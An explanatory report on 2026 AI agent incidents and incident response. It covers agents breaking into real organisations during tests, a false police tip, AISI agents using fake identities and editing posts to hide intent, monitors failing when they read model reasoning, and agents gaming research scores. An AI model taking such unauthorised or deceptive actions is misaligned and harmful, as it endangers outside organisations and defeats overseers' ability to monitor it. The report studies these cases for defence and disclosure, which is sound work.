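The argument that the warnings are clear only in hindsight is strongest for the first notes in May. An agent asking for a missing file is not an obvious sign of a coming attack on another company, and OpenAI describes the July incident as the first known case of agents attacking collectively without authorization. The argument is weaker for 27 June, when responders already knew that agents were coordinating and moving through the network. It hardly applies by 5 July, when staff had confirmed that agents had taken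 over an internal service. That was reason enough to watch the service closely after restarting it, even if staff could not foresee an attack on Hugging Face. The agents built a new message board there within about a day of the restart, and OpenAI did not notice until 19 July.

Williams is therefore right about the monitoring, though "negligence" is harder to establish from the published record. He describes the security team as if everyone in it had the same knowledge, but the July leaders apparently didn't know what the June responders had learned. That is still a failure of incident response, but it needs a different fix, since more alerts would not have helped if the people on call didn't pass on what they meant. In a blameless review, investigators would ask why a low grade seemed reasonable at the time. OpenAI partly answers this when it writes that agents' behaviour doesn't always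 fit its existing categories of safety and security incidents, so staff may have had no severity level to assign to a message board.

OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff handled the early signals. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company over the incident, and that other states have asked it to preserve its documents. State officials may therefore obtain the internal records before OpenAI finishes its review.

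## Late discovery: Anthropic's test breaches, the Medicare portal and the duty to report

A week after the intrusion ended, OpenAI told Hugging Face who had attacked it. Other organizations waited much longer to learn that an AI agent had been in their systems, and some might never have known if the developer had not told them. The delay has three parts. The first lasts from the agent's action until the people responsible for the agent discover it. The second lasts until those affected are notified and can change passwords or check their records. The third lasts until the incident is published and everyone else can look for the same fault.

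Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) were training or testing the agents in these cases, or using them internally, and none of the agents was a product that a customer was using.

### The three breaches Anthropic disclosed in July

Anthropic began searching its test records on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organizations. The models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its products.

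Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the test environment, which belonged to an outside firm, Irregular, was connected to the internet because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other.

Claude Opus 4.7 caused what Anthropic considered the most serious impact. Its fictional target shared a name with a real website, and in four runs the model attacked the real company instead. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it recognized that the system was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, and 15 real systems ran it within an hour. One of them belonged to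 a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further into the company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic had identified all three incidents by 24 July. It contacted the organizations on 27 July but couldn't reach one of them. The other two had not noticed the intrusions. Discovery therefore depended on Anthropic's own transcripts, which already contained the evidence. Before July, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the tests had finished.

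### A fourth breach and smaller cases

In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Greg Casar of Texas listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including whether it could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its July search had missed. One of these transcripts recorded a breach in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

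Anthropic disclosed this breach on 9 September in an assessment of all four incidents. By then it had searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan had flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The new assessment also made one of the July cases look worse, because its summary includes Opus 4.7's deletion of records at the real company, which Anthropic had not mentioned in July.

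On 9 October Anthropic reported further cases, which it considered less severe. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude Mythos Preview ran commands on a university's server through a flaw in a public tool. Other models submitted real forms by mistake or accessed public data that normally costs money.

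A false tip to the police is the case with the most complete dates. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, including a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the page's form and claimed to remember someone "matching the description", although the page described no suspect. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

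A spam filter caught the tip before any investigator saw it. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, stopped the automated testing process and added a validation step for future tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. Anthropic told the police on 7 October. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

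### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent exceeded its task and reached the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance. The Australian government learned of this on 10 September, 84 days later. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, calls the event a breach and lists it among incidents that happened during training or evaluation.

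The piece doesn't give the date OpenAI discovered the agent's action. If OpenAI found it in June, the delay was mostly a failure to tell the victim, and a firm deadline for notice would have helped. If OpenAI didn't find it until September, the delay was mostly a failure of monitoring, and such a deadline would have changed little. TechRadar's account also omits what the agent did on the portal and whether it opened anyone's records, so it isn't enough to grade severity.

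### AISI's tests

AISI discovered its incident much sooner. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. To measure the most the models could do, AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations across 10 of the runs.

The models misbehaved in 10 of 122 runs overall, but the rate differed by model. GPT-5.6 Sol took 2 of the 19 actions, both in one of its 35 runs. Mythos 5 took the other 17, so it misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

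In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it, and when someone challenged the agent, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Agents also left messages and accounts that later agents found and used, as agents had at OpenAI.

The actions began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on someone being alert.

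### The three intervals compared

| Incident | Action | Discovery | Notice | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three breaches | Earliest in April 2026, day not published | 24 July | 27 July, one organization not reached | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth breach | January 2026, day not published | August, day not published | Date not published | 9 September |
| Anthropic, false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |
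| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | Unknown | 10 September | Exact date unclear |
| AISI, 19 actions | 25–28 July | 28 July | GitHub before publication, day not published | 4 August |

For Anthropic's earliest July case, discovery took between 85 and 114 days, depending on which day in April it occurred. Notice and publication then took three days each. The fourth breach went undiscovered for at least six months. For the police tip, discovery took 72 days, notice 9 and publication 2. AISI discovered its incident within three days and published its account a week later.

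Most of Anthropic's delay came before it discovered the breaches, so faster notification alone would have done little for the affected organizations. AISI discovered its incident quickly because a general network traffic monitor was running during the tests. AISI thinks a monitor built for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

Late notice can also mean that evidence is deleted before anyone knows to save it. TechRadar gives 90 days as a typical period for keeping logs. OpenAI notified Australia six days before that period would have ended. Notice of Anthropic's earliest July case came 88 to 117 days after the event, so the affected organization may already have deleted the logs showing what Claude did. TechRadar also reports that Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May.

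### Different causes need different repairs

Treating the Hugging Face, Anthropic and AISI incidents as one problem "will lead to the wrong remediation", according to a comparison written for company lawyers on Mondaq. The same is true of the Medicare, Anthropic and AISI incidents.

| Incident | Main cause | Repair that fits | What the repair leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's four breaches | Misconfiguration left a supposedly offline test connected | Verify the isolation before every evaluation | How the model behaves where it is meant to have internet access |
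| Medicare portal | An agent exceeded its task | Restrict which sites and accounts the agent can use, and compare its actions with the task | Harmful actions on a site it may use |
| AISI's tests | Internet access was on by design | Allow only the connections a test needs, and watch them live | Harm through an allowed connection |

AISI had connected its agents to the internet intentionally, so a check for accidental access would not have helped. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It will now require staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the permitted scope. AISI is therefore adding checks that tasks are solvable, though agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything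 they needed.

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to behave as its developers intend). Its reason was that the models had been told everything was simulated. In September it withdrew part of that explanation, admitting that it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

Anthropic got the new evidence by restarting the models partway through the recorded runs and changing what they could see, as an investigator might have done at Replit. When Anthropic made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous. The research model had stopped on its own in the original run but continued in most reruns, so its good behaviour may have been luck. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to attack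 when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized it.

These results suggest that different models need different repairs, even with the same misconfiguration. A clear statement of scope would probably have restrained Opus 4.7, but might not have been enough for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks it made Mythos 5 worse by leaving out some training tasks that reward a model for accepting that it can't finish a task. It had suspected that these training tasks made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them more usable.

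Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the software running the exercise was designed to provoke bad behaviour. The models were also correct when they concluded that they were in a simulation.

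Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four breaches. This is consistent with the new diagnosis, because isolation blocks the route to outside systems regardless of what the model would do with it. But AISI's tests show what Mythos 5 sometimes did when it had a route.

### Why monitors can miss a breach

Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have shortened the first interval. The live monitors it built after the incidents reliably caught the behaviour but, like OpenAI's improved monitor, they were tested on events their developers already knew about.

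Another monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 breach. It flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic hid the reasoning and showed the monitor only the prompts, the actions and their results, it flagged about 50 per cent.

For the research model, the reasoning had the opposite effect. The monitor would have flagged that incident, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm in its reasoning. A company could therefore have the monitor check each run twice, with and without the reasoning, and have a person review the run if either check raises an alarm. This would produce more false alarms, but OpenAI's new rules depend heavily on monitors that read reasoning, and Anthropic's result shows one way such monitors can fail.

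### What Anthropic paused, changed and resumed

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review found the first suspicious transcripts. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes what happened next.

| Work on unreleased models | Pause | Main change | Status on 31 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal cyber evaluations | Brief | Live monitoring, and stronger isolation for high-risk tests | Running again |
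| Cyber evaluations by outside partners | After the incidents, length not published | Partners must commit to a set of practices | Running again |
| Higher-risk environments for reinforcement learning | Several weeks | A similar monitor, adapted so that models don't learn to evade it | Most training running again, some environments still paused |

The new monitor looks for a model that aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. It blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched recent internal evaluations for similar problems and found misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to a break-in outside the test environment.

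Partners must now run cyber tests without internet access by default and verify this before each evaluation. They should also let the model try to escape under close supervision first, confirm that the task is solvable, and monitor each run live. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic will work with the partner to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope.

The new practices also cover the wording of prompts. A partner should write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If someone misconfigures the network, the second sentence becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as fake. The first still applies, but it is only an instruction, so the partner also needs the isolation and the monitor.

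Anthropic admits that its earlier security work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". In the spring, as part of that work, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and it froze changes to its training environments for roughly a month. Its August practices for partners apply to cyber tests, but the police tip came from a general exercise on web pages. According to Search Engine Journal, Anthropic has since extended its cutoff of live internet access to cover all internal evaluations. Ghaffary describes the change more narrowly, as a restriction on some types of access.

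METR has agreed to investigate the four breaches independently. Its agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks and gives METR access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information.

### Manifold's ledger of public incidents

The security company Manifold has collected 59 public incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days. Disclosures gave a full root cause for only 24 per cent of the incidents, and the exact model and version for 12 per cent.

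The second figure matters for repairs because without the model and version, another company using the same agent can't tell whether it has the same problem, and nobody can repeat the test. Anthropic named three of the four models in its breaches, but one of those was an early version that the public never had. Anthropic identified the fourth only as an internal research model.

The 70-day figure combines all three intervals, so it can't show whether companies are slow to notice incidents or slow to report them. IT Brew also doesn't explain whether a post such as Anthropic's in July counts as one incident or three, which would affect the median.

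The larger problem is that a ledger of public cases omits every incident that a company has kept quiet or has not yet found. It also omits recent incidents that are slow to surface, since an action in September 2026 could appear in the autumn's ledger only if someone published it within weeks. The true median delay is therefore probably longer than 70 days.

Manifold also benefits from concern about badly documented incidents. SiliconANGLE's *Manifest platform from Manifold targets AI agent supply chain security gaps* (2026) describes a product that maps the tools and other software a company's agents depend on. The figures still usefully describe what companies publish, since anyone can check them against the disclosures.

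Hal Lonas, the technology chief of the identity-checking company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days "might as well be two years", though he accepts that the right delay depends on the incident and how long the repair takes. Jack Nelson, the security chief of the software company Ivanti, would often tell customers before the public. When a test breaches an outside organization, the people to tell first may not be customers. For example, the security company that ran Claude's package had no part in the test.

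### Legal deadlines by severity

Laws on AI incidents, much like a company's severity scale, define classes of event and set a deadline for each. Four sets of rules matter most for the developers discussed here.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident | January 2026 |
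| California's SB 53, imminent danger | Frontier developers, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours after discovering an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models, to the state | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most other serious incidents | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
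| EU code of practice | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Underlying duty since August 2025 |

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its definition of a critical safety incident has four parts. The first is unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that "results in death or bodily injury". The second is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", where a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The third is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".

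The fourth part covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", even if no one is harmed. But the deception must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". If an agent falsifies its records during a hacking test, lawyers could disagree about whether the test was designed to elicit that behaviour or only hacking.

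New York amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's definitions closely, so the main difference for a developer is New York's three-day reporting deadline. Three days is little time to reconstruct what an agent did over thousands of steps, but the period starts only when the developer has determined that an incident occurred, so a slow investigation also delays the deadline.

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to a person's health, "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure", a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 applies this definition to high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI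 Enters Into Force* (2026), the high-risk rules are now due to start in December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 depends on those rules, so it has little practical effect until they start.

Under the EU Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice sets specific deadlines for these reports. It is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it meets the Act's requirements. The code is the only one of the four with a category for serious cybersecurity breaches, so it best fits the case of an agent that breaks into another company's systems.

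Under both sets of EU rules, a developer has 2 days to report a disruption of infrastructure but 10 to report a death, so the deadlines don't depend on severity alone. This is probably because authorities can still limit a disruption that is under way. A company's own scale also separates severity from priority.

### Incidents below every threshold

The two state laws and the EU rules mostly grade the harm that has occurred. CVSS and AIVSS grade what a weakness could allow. Many of the most informative agent incidents caused little harm, so several kinds would fall below all four sets of thresholds:

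- An agent tries to plant malicious code or break into a system, and a person or a guardrail stops it.
- An agent submits a false or unwanted form that causes no serious harm.
- An agent gets around a fee or a restriction to read data that is otherwise public.
- An agent deletes a customer's data, and the customer restores it without serious loss.
- A test that should be offline turns out to have internet access, but no agent uses it to do harm.

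An actual intrusion is harder to classify. If an agent steals credentials and copies a few hundred records, and nobody is hurt, the event doesn't meet the first three parts of California's definition. It meets the fourth only if the agent also deceived its own developer in the way the law describes. The EU code might cover it, depending on whether the breach is "serious" and whether the Act covers the model. Older data protection laws may also require a report, whether a person or an agent caused the leak.

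The state laws bind developers of frontier models, so they would not require a report from an independent evaluator that tests someone else's model, however serious the incident. They also would not apply to the furniture maker if its email assistant sent a supplier's invoice to a stranger.

None of the four sets of rules has a deadline for the first interval, because each deadline is counted from when the company discovers or confirms the incident. The required reports also go to authorities, so a university or a police department would not have learned from them alone that an agent had used its website. A company that wants to protect outsiders has to set its own deadline for telling them. It also has to set a deadline for reviewing the records of each test, because the notice period can't start until someone has looked at them.

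According to Ghaffary, Trump administration officials said on 9 October that they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and address security incidents involving their models. Her report mentions no deadline and no minimum severity. If there is no minimum, the requirement would extend to cases as small as a false form. A week later, three US agencies published guidance that also recommends telling affected parties, but Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* stresses that the guidance is voluntary and creates no legal duty to report.

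## AIR: turning an agent's incident into a rule

Anthropic's transcripts recorded its models' break-ins, but the company took months to find them. AIR (Agent Incident Response) is a research system that checks for an incident after every step an agent takes. When it finds one, it has the agent undo what it can and write a rule to prevent a repeat. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) tested the system on benchmark tasks, not in a product with customers.

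### How AIR handles an incident

Before the agent starts work, a developer writes rules in a small language made for the purpose. In the paper's main example, someone asks a coding agent to tidy a project folder and report on the system's configuration. The agent copies a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder, although nobody asked for anything dangerous. This rule deals with it:

| Line of the rule | Meaning |
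|---|---|
| `rule @copy_sensitive_file` | The rule's name |
| `trigger python_repl` | Consider this rule whenever the agent has just run Python code |
| `check` a sensitive file has been copied into an unprotected directory | The condition that makes the event an incident |
| `remediate` delete the copied sensitive file, | Containment |
| then confirm that no other sensitive files remain exposed in the working directory | Recovery |
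| `end` | The end of the rule |

After each step, AIR selects the rules whose trigger matches the tool the agent has just used. The agent itself then decides whether each rule's check is true, using the result of the step, its recent history and anything it can inspect in its environment. If a check is true, the agent carries out the remediation with its own tools and abandons the original task.

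AIR next gives the agent a record of the incident, including its plan and the tool call, and prompts it to write a guardrail rule. In the example, the new rule's check is "plan suggests copying files from system directories into user-level folders", and the rule ends in `block` instead of a remediation. From then on, AIR checks each new plan against this rule before any tool runs and stops the action if the plan matches.

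Software blocks the plan, but a language model decides whether the plan matches the rule. The guardrail is therefore stronger than Lemkin's code freeze at Replit but weaker than withholding a permission. Hidden text that fools the agent might also fool this check. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AIR depends on the agent's reasoning, and suggest passing doubtful cases to a person. They did not test AIR against attackers who know about it and try to get around it.

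### Detection, remediation and prevention rates

Xiao and colleagues tested three kinds of agent, all built on OpenAI's GPT-5. The code agent received 30 risky requests in each of 25 categories, such as deleting sensitive files. The embodied agent, which acts in a simulated home, received 25 tasks for each of 10 hazards. In one example, it pours coffee onto a television that is on. The computer-use agent, which worked in a web browser, received 30 tasks for each of 7 risks, such as phishing emails.

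The results exclude the many tasks that caused no incident because the agent refused or wasn't capable enough. People judged whether an incident had occurred and whether the response had worked. The totals below add up the paper's results by category, and the percentages are shares of all incidents.

| | Code | Embodied | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 750 | 250 | 210 |
| Incidents | 567 | 143 | 47 |
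| Detected | 542 (95.6%) | 143 (100%) | 44 (93.6%) |
| Remediated | 122 of the 122 considered reversible | 134 (93.7%) | 43 (91.5%) |
| New rule judged to prevent the same incident | 535 (94.4%) | 138 (96.5%) | 43 (91.5%) |

These rates are high, but the conditions were favourable. Developers wrote the rules from the datasets' own descriptions of the risks, so they knew what kinds of incident to expect. A company would seldom have such descriptions before its first incident.

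The hand judgements are also inconsistent. AIR is supposed to write a rule only after it detects an incident, but in one category of faulty code it detected 19 of 30 incidents and the paper counts 25 successful new rules. Xiao and colleagues explain the low detection rate by saying that the agent often didn't produce the fault. If so, those tasks should not have counted as incidents.

Xiao and colleagues knew of no comparable system to use as a baseline, so they tested AIR by removing parts of it. Without written remediation steps, the agent had to work out its own clean-up, and the success rate fell from above 90 per cent to 81 per cent for the embodied agent and 77 per cent for the computer-use agent. Agents, like human responders, therefore do better when the response to an incident is decided in advance.

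In another test, GPT-5 wrote the initial rules in place of the developers, and nobody corrected them. Detection fell to 84.6 per cent for the code agent and 88.6 per cent for the computer-use agent. Some rules were too narrow. For example, a rule about putting a metal fork in the microwave could miss other dangerous objects. Others were so vague that they risked false alarms, and some called for impossible steps such as restoring a deleted file. A person should therefore review automatically written rules before they take effect.

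### Harm that AIR can't undo, and the cost of checking

AIR's first check comes after the step, so it cannot prevent the first incident of a kind. Of the 567 incidents with the code agent, 445 were in categories that Xiao and colleagues mark as irreversible, such as posting sensitive files online. That number is probably too high, because some of these categories consist of faulty code that someone could still correct. But nobody can recall a file once strangers have downloaded it. For such cases, a company would also need permissions that prevent the first incident, or backups like those that saved Lemkin's data.

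Remediation can itself cause harm. Under the paper's phishing rule, the agent deletes the suspicious message from the inbox. The user loses a real message if the agent has misjudged it, and investigators lose evidence if the message was phishing. Moving the message to a separate folder would avoid both problems.

To look for false alarms, Xiao and colleagues gave the embodied agent 50 safe tasks that closely resembled dangerous ones, such as microwaving a potato rather than a fork. They gave the computer-use agent 35 ordinary browser tasks. AIR mistook none of the 85 for an incident. If these tasks were a random sample of ordinary work, the actual rate of false alarms could still be as high as 3.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The browser test is weak evidence because the agent did not complete 27 of the 35 tasks, for reasons unrelated to AIR.

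These tests counted safe tasks that AIR mistook for incidents, but Xiao and colleagues do not report how often the new guardrail rules blocked safe plans. They also report no false alarm test for the code agent. The rule against copying system files could easily block legitimate work. The original request was for a report on the system's configuration, which may well require copies of harmless system files.

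Checking also made safe tasks take 44 per cent longer for the embodied agent (39.6 seconds instead of 27.4) and 40 per cent longer for the computer-use agent (90.6 instead of 64.8). Xiao and colleagues suggest reducing the delay by running a smaller, faster model alongside the agent, or by checking only code that matches a risky pattern. Writing the new rule after an incident took 36 to 94 seconds on average, depending on the agent. A person would hardly be faster, though these times don't include review.

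### Does one rule stop the variants?

The prevention rates above count only repeats of the same incident. Xiao and colleagues tested for wider protection by running a random sample of tasks three times while AIR added or refined guardrail rules.

| Agent | Tasks | Incidents in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Guardrail rules at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Embodied | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
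| Computer use | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Nine rules stopped 54 incidents, so one rule can cover several similar tasks. But each round used the same tasks, so AIR had already encountered the incidents it later prevented. A fair test of variants would need tasks that weren't used to write the rules. The sample also consisted of risky tasks, so a rule that blocked everything would have scored perfectly.

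The example rule has another gap. It triggers only when an agent uses the tool for running Python, so AIR would not consult it if the agent copied the same file with a different tool. The code agent's test couldn't reveal this because that agent had only the Python tool and one for inspecting its surroundings.

Conventional software has the same problem with incomplete repairs. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws, counted how many zero-days (flaws that attackers exploit before a patch is available) were variants of known flaws. The counts appear in Stone's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021), a later count by Stone (2022), and Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023).

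| Period | Exploited zero-days detected | Variants of known flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| January to mid-June 2022 | 18 | At least 9 | At least 50% |
| All of 2022 | 41 | 17 | 41% |

Many of the earlier patches had blocked only the route that the known attack took, so attackers reached the same fault another way. Apple's patch for one flaw set a maximum for a size but no minimum. Between 2018 and 2020, one attacker exploited four similar flaws in Internet Explorer. One of Microsoft's patches for these flaws didn't stop the original demonstration, so replaying it would have exposed the mistake. Another fix, made in 2013 to WebKit, the software behind Apple's Safari browser, worked until a change in 2016 brought the flaw back. Attackers were exploiting it by 2022.

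These counts show that attackers regularly return to flaws that someone thought were fixed. They don't show how often repairs fail, because they start from exploited flaws rather than all patches. The rise since 2020 may partly reflect better detection of variants.

Google calls a patch complete only if it is both correct (nobody can exploit the flaw any more) and comprehensive (it covers every place where the flaw occurs). A programmer can search the code for those places, but when an agent follows instructions hidden in text, nobody can list every way an attacker might word the same request. A rule about the action, such as copying system files, will therefore cover more variants than a rule about the wording of the attack.

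Even rules about actions can be incomplete, as two findings in ChatGPT show. The security company Radware discovered the first, ShadowLeak, the email attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. OpenAI told Radware on 3 September 2025 that it had fixed the flaw, according to Radware's announcement in CIO Influence (2025). On 26 September Radware reported a second set of attacks. Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains that OpenAI had restricted what ChatGPT could do with web addresses to stop earlier leaks. The new attack got data out without breaking that restriction. It could also store the attacker's instructions in ChatGPT's memory, so the leak continued in later conversations.

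OpenAI fixed the second finding on 16 December, 81 days after the report. Radware sells protection for agents, so it has a reason to stress the weakness of OpenAI's repair, but the dates and the second fix support its main point. OpenAI's restriction covered only one way of leaking data, when it needed a rule that private data must not reach an outsider by any route. That rule is much harder to enforce without cutting off the web access that makes the agent useful.

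### Repair by retraining

A company that controls the model can also try to train the bad behaviour out of it, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for their browser agents. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could develop such training themselves. The study, which Anthropic published in August, covers ten failures, including prompt injection, deception and privacy violations.

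For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The agents knew the benchmarks' names and their own scores, but not the test questions. They could not use a stronger model to produce the training data.

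The score measures how much of the gap to a perfect result the training closes:

Gap closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

If a model resists 60 per cent of attacks before training and 90 per cent afterwards, training has closed 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 75 per cent of the gap to full resistance. Chen and colleagues combined the results from n benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the nth root. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would therefore score zero overall. An ordinary average would give it 60 per cent and hide the failure on the third benchmark.

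Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the result on a benchmark the agents had not been told about. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. However, when the agents could train against only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. Retraining therefore has the same weakness as a rule written from one incident, and the remedy is to work from several versions of the failure.

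The methods also beat the best ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. The best data set had about 2,400 examples and closed 65 per cent of the gap. The released model closed 72 per cent after Anthropic's full alignment training. The comparison covers only the ten failures, so it doesn't mean that 2,400 examples could replace the rest of that training.

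The agents sometimes cheated, and a monitor flagged 39 of their 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent). In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. In others, an agent imitated the benchmark's format in its training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection might succeed. AIR has no comparable check on the agent that writes its guardrail rules.

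AIR can add a rule in about a minute, and a person can read, correct or delete it. The furniture maker could write such a rule, but it couldn't retrain a model that belongs to its supplier. Retraining can change how the model responds to attacks that nobody has written a rule for, but even the best result in the study left 4 per cent of the gap. A company that needs to rule out a particular action, such as a payment to an unknown account, should therefore block it in software and use retraining to reduce how often the block is needed.

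Retraining also requires a way to measure the failure. Chen and colleagues note that new or rare failures have no benchmarks, which is usually the case the day after an unexpected incident. They did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Anthropic's blog published the same study under a title with the claim that automated researchers can "reliably" mitigate alignment failures. The paper's own title fits the evidence better because it covers only well-characterized failures.

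### What stricter rules cost

Both kinds of repair can stop an agent from doing legitimate work. Training may make a model refuse more requests, as Anthropic points out, and a rule may block a harmless action that resembles a dangerous one. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly reduced general knowledge, mathematical ability or the ability to follow instructions, but a model could pass all three tests and still be worse at office work such as handling mail. They checked whether models had begun to refuse harmless requests only for the larger models, not in their main experiments.

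When attacks are rare, even a rule that seldom makes mistakes can block many legitimate messages for each attack. If an assistant handles 10,000 ordinary messages for every malicious one, a rule that wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the ordinary messages will block 100 of them for each attack. At that rate, users will probably work around the rule or stop reading what they approve.

### Retesting the failure, its variants and ordinary work

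A retest should measure all of this at once. In an invented example, the furniture maker compares three repairs for the email assistant that forwarded an invoice to a stranger. The tester replays the original attack 50 times. She also tries ten variants ten times each, including requests for contracts and for invoice details pasted into a reply, and gives the assistant 200 ordinary tasks.

| Rule | Original attack succeeds | Variants succeed | Ordinary tasks completed |
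|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 15 of 50 | 28 of 100 | 190 of 200 |
| Block invoices to outside addresses | 0 of 50 | 22 of 100 | 184 of 200 |
| Block all messages to outside addresses | 0 of 50 | 0 of 100 | 96 of 200 |
| Hold messages to unlisted addresses for a clerk | 0 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 187 of 200, including 14 that a clerk approved |

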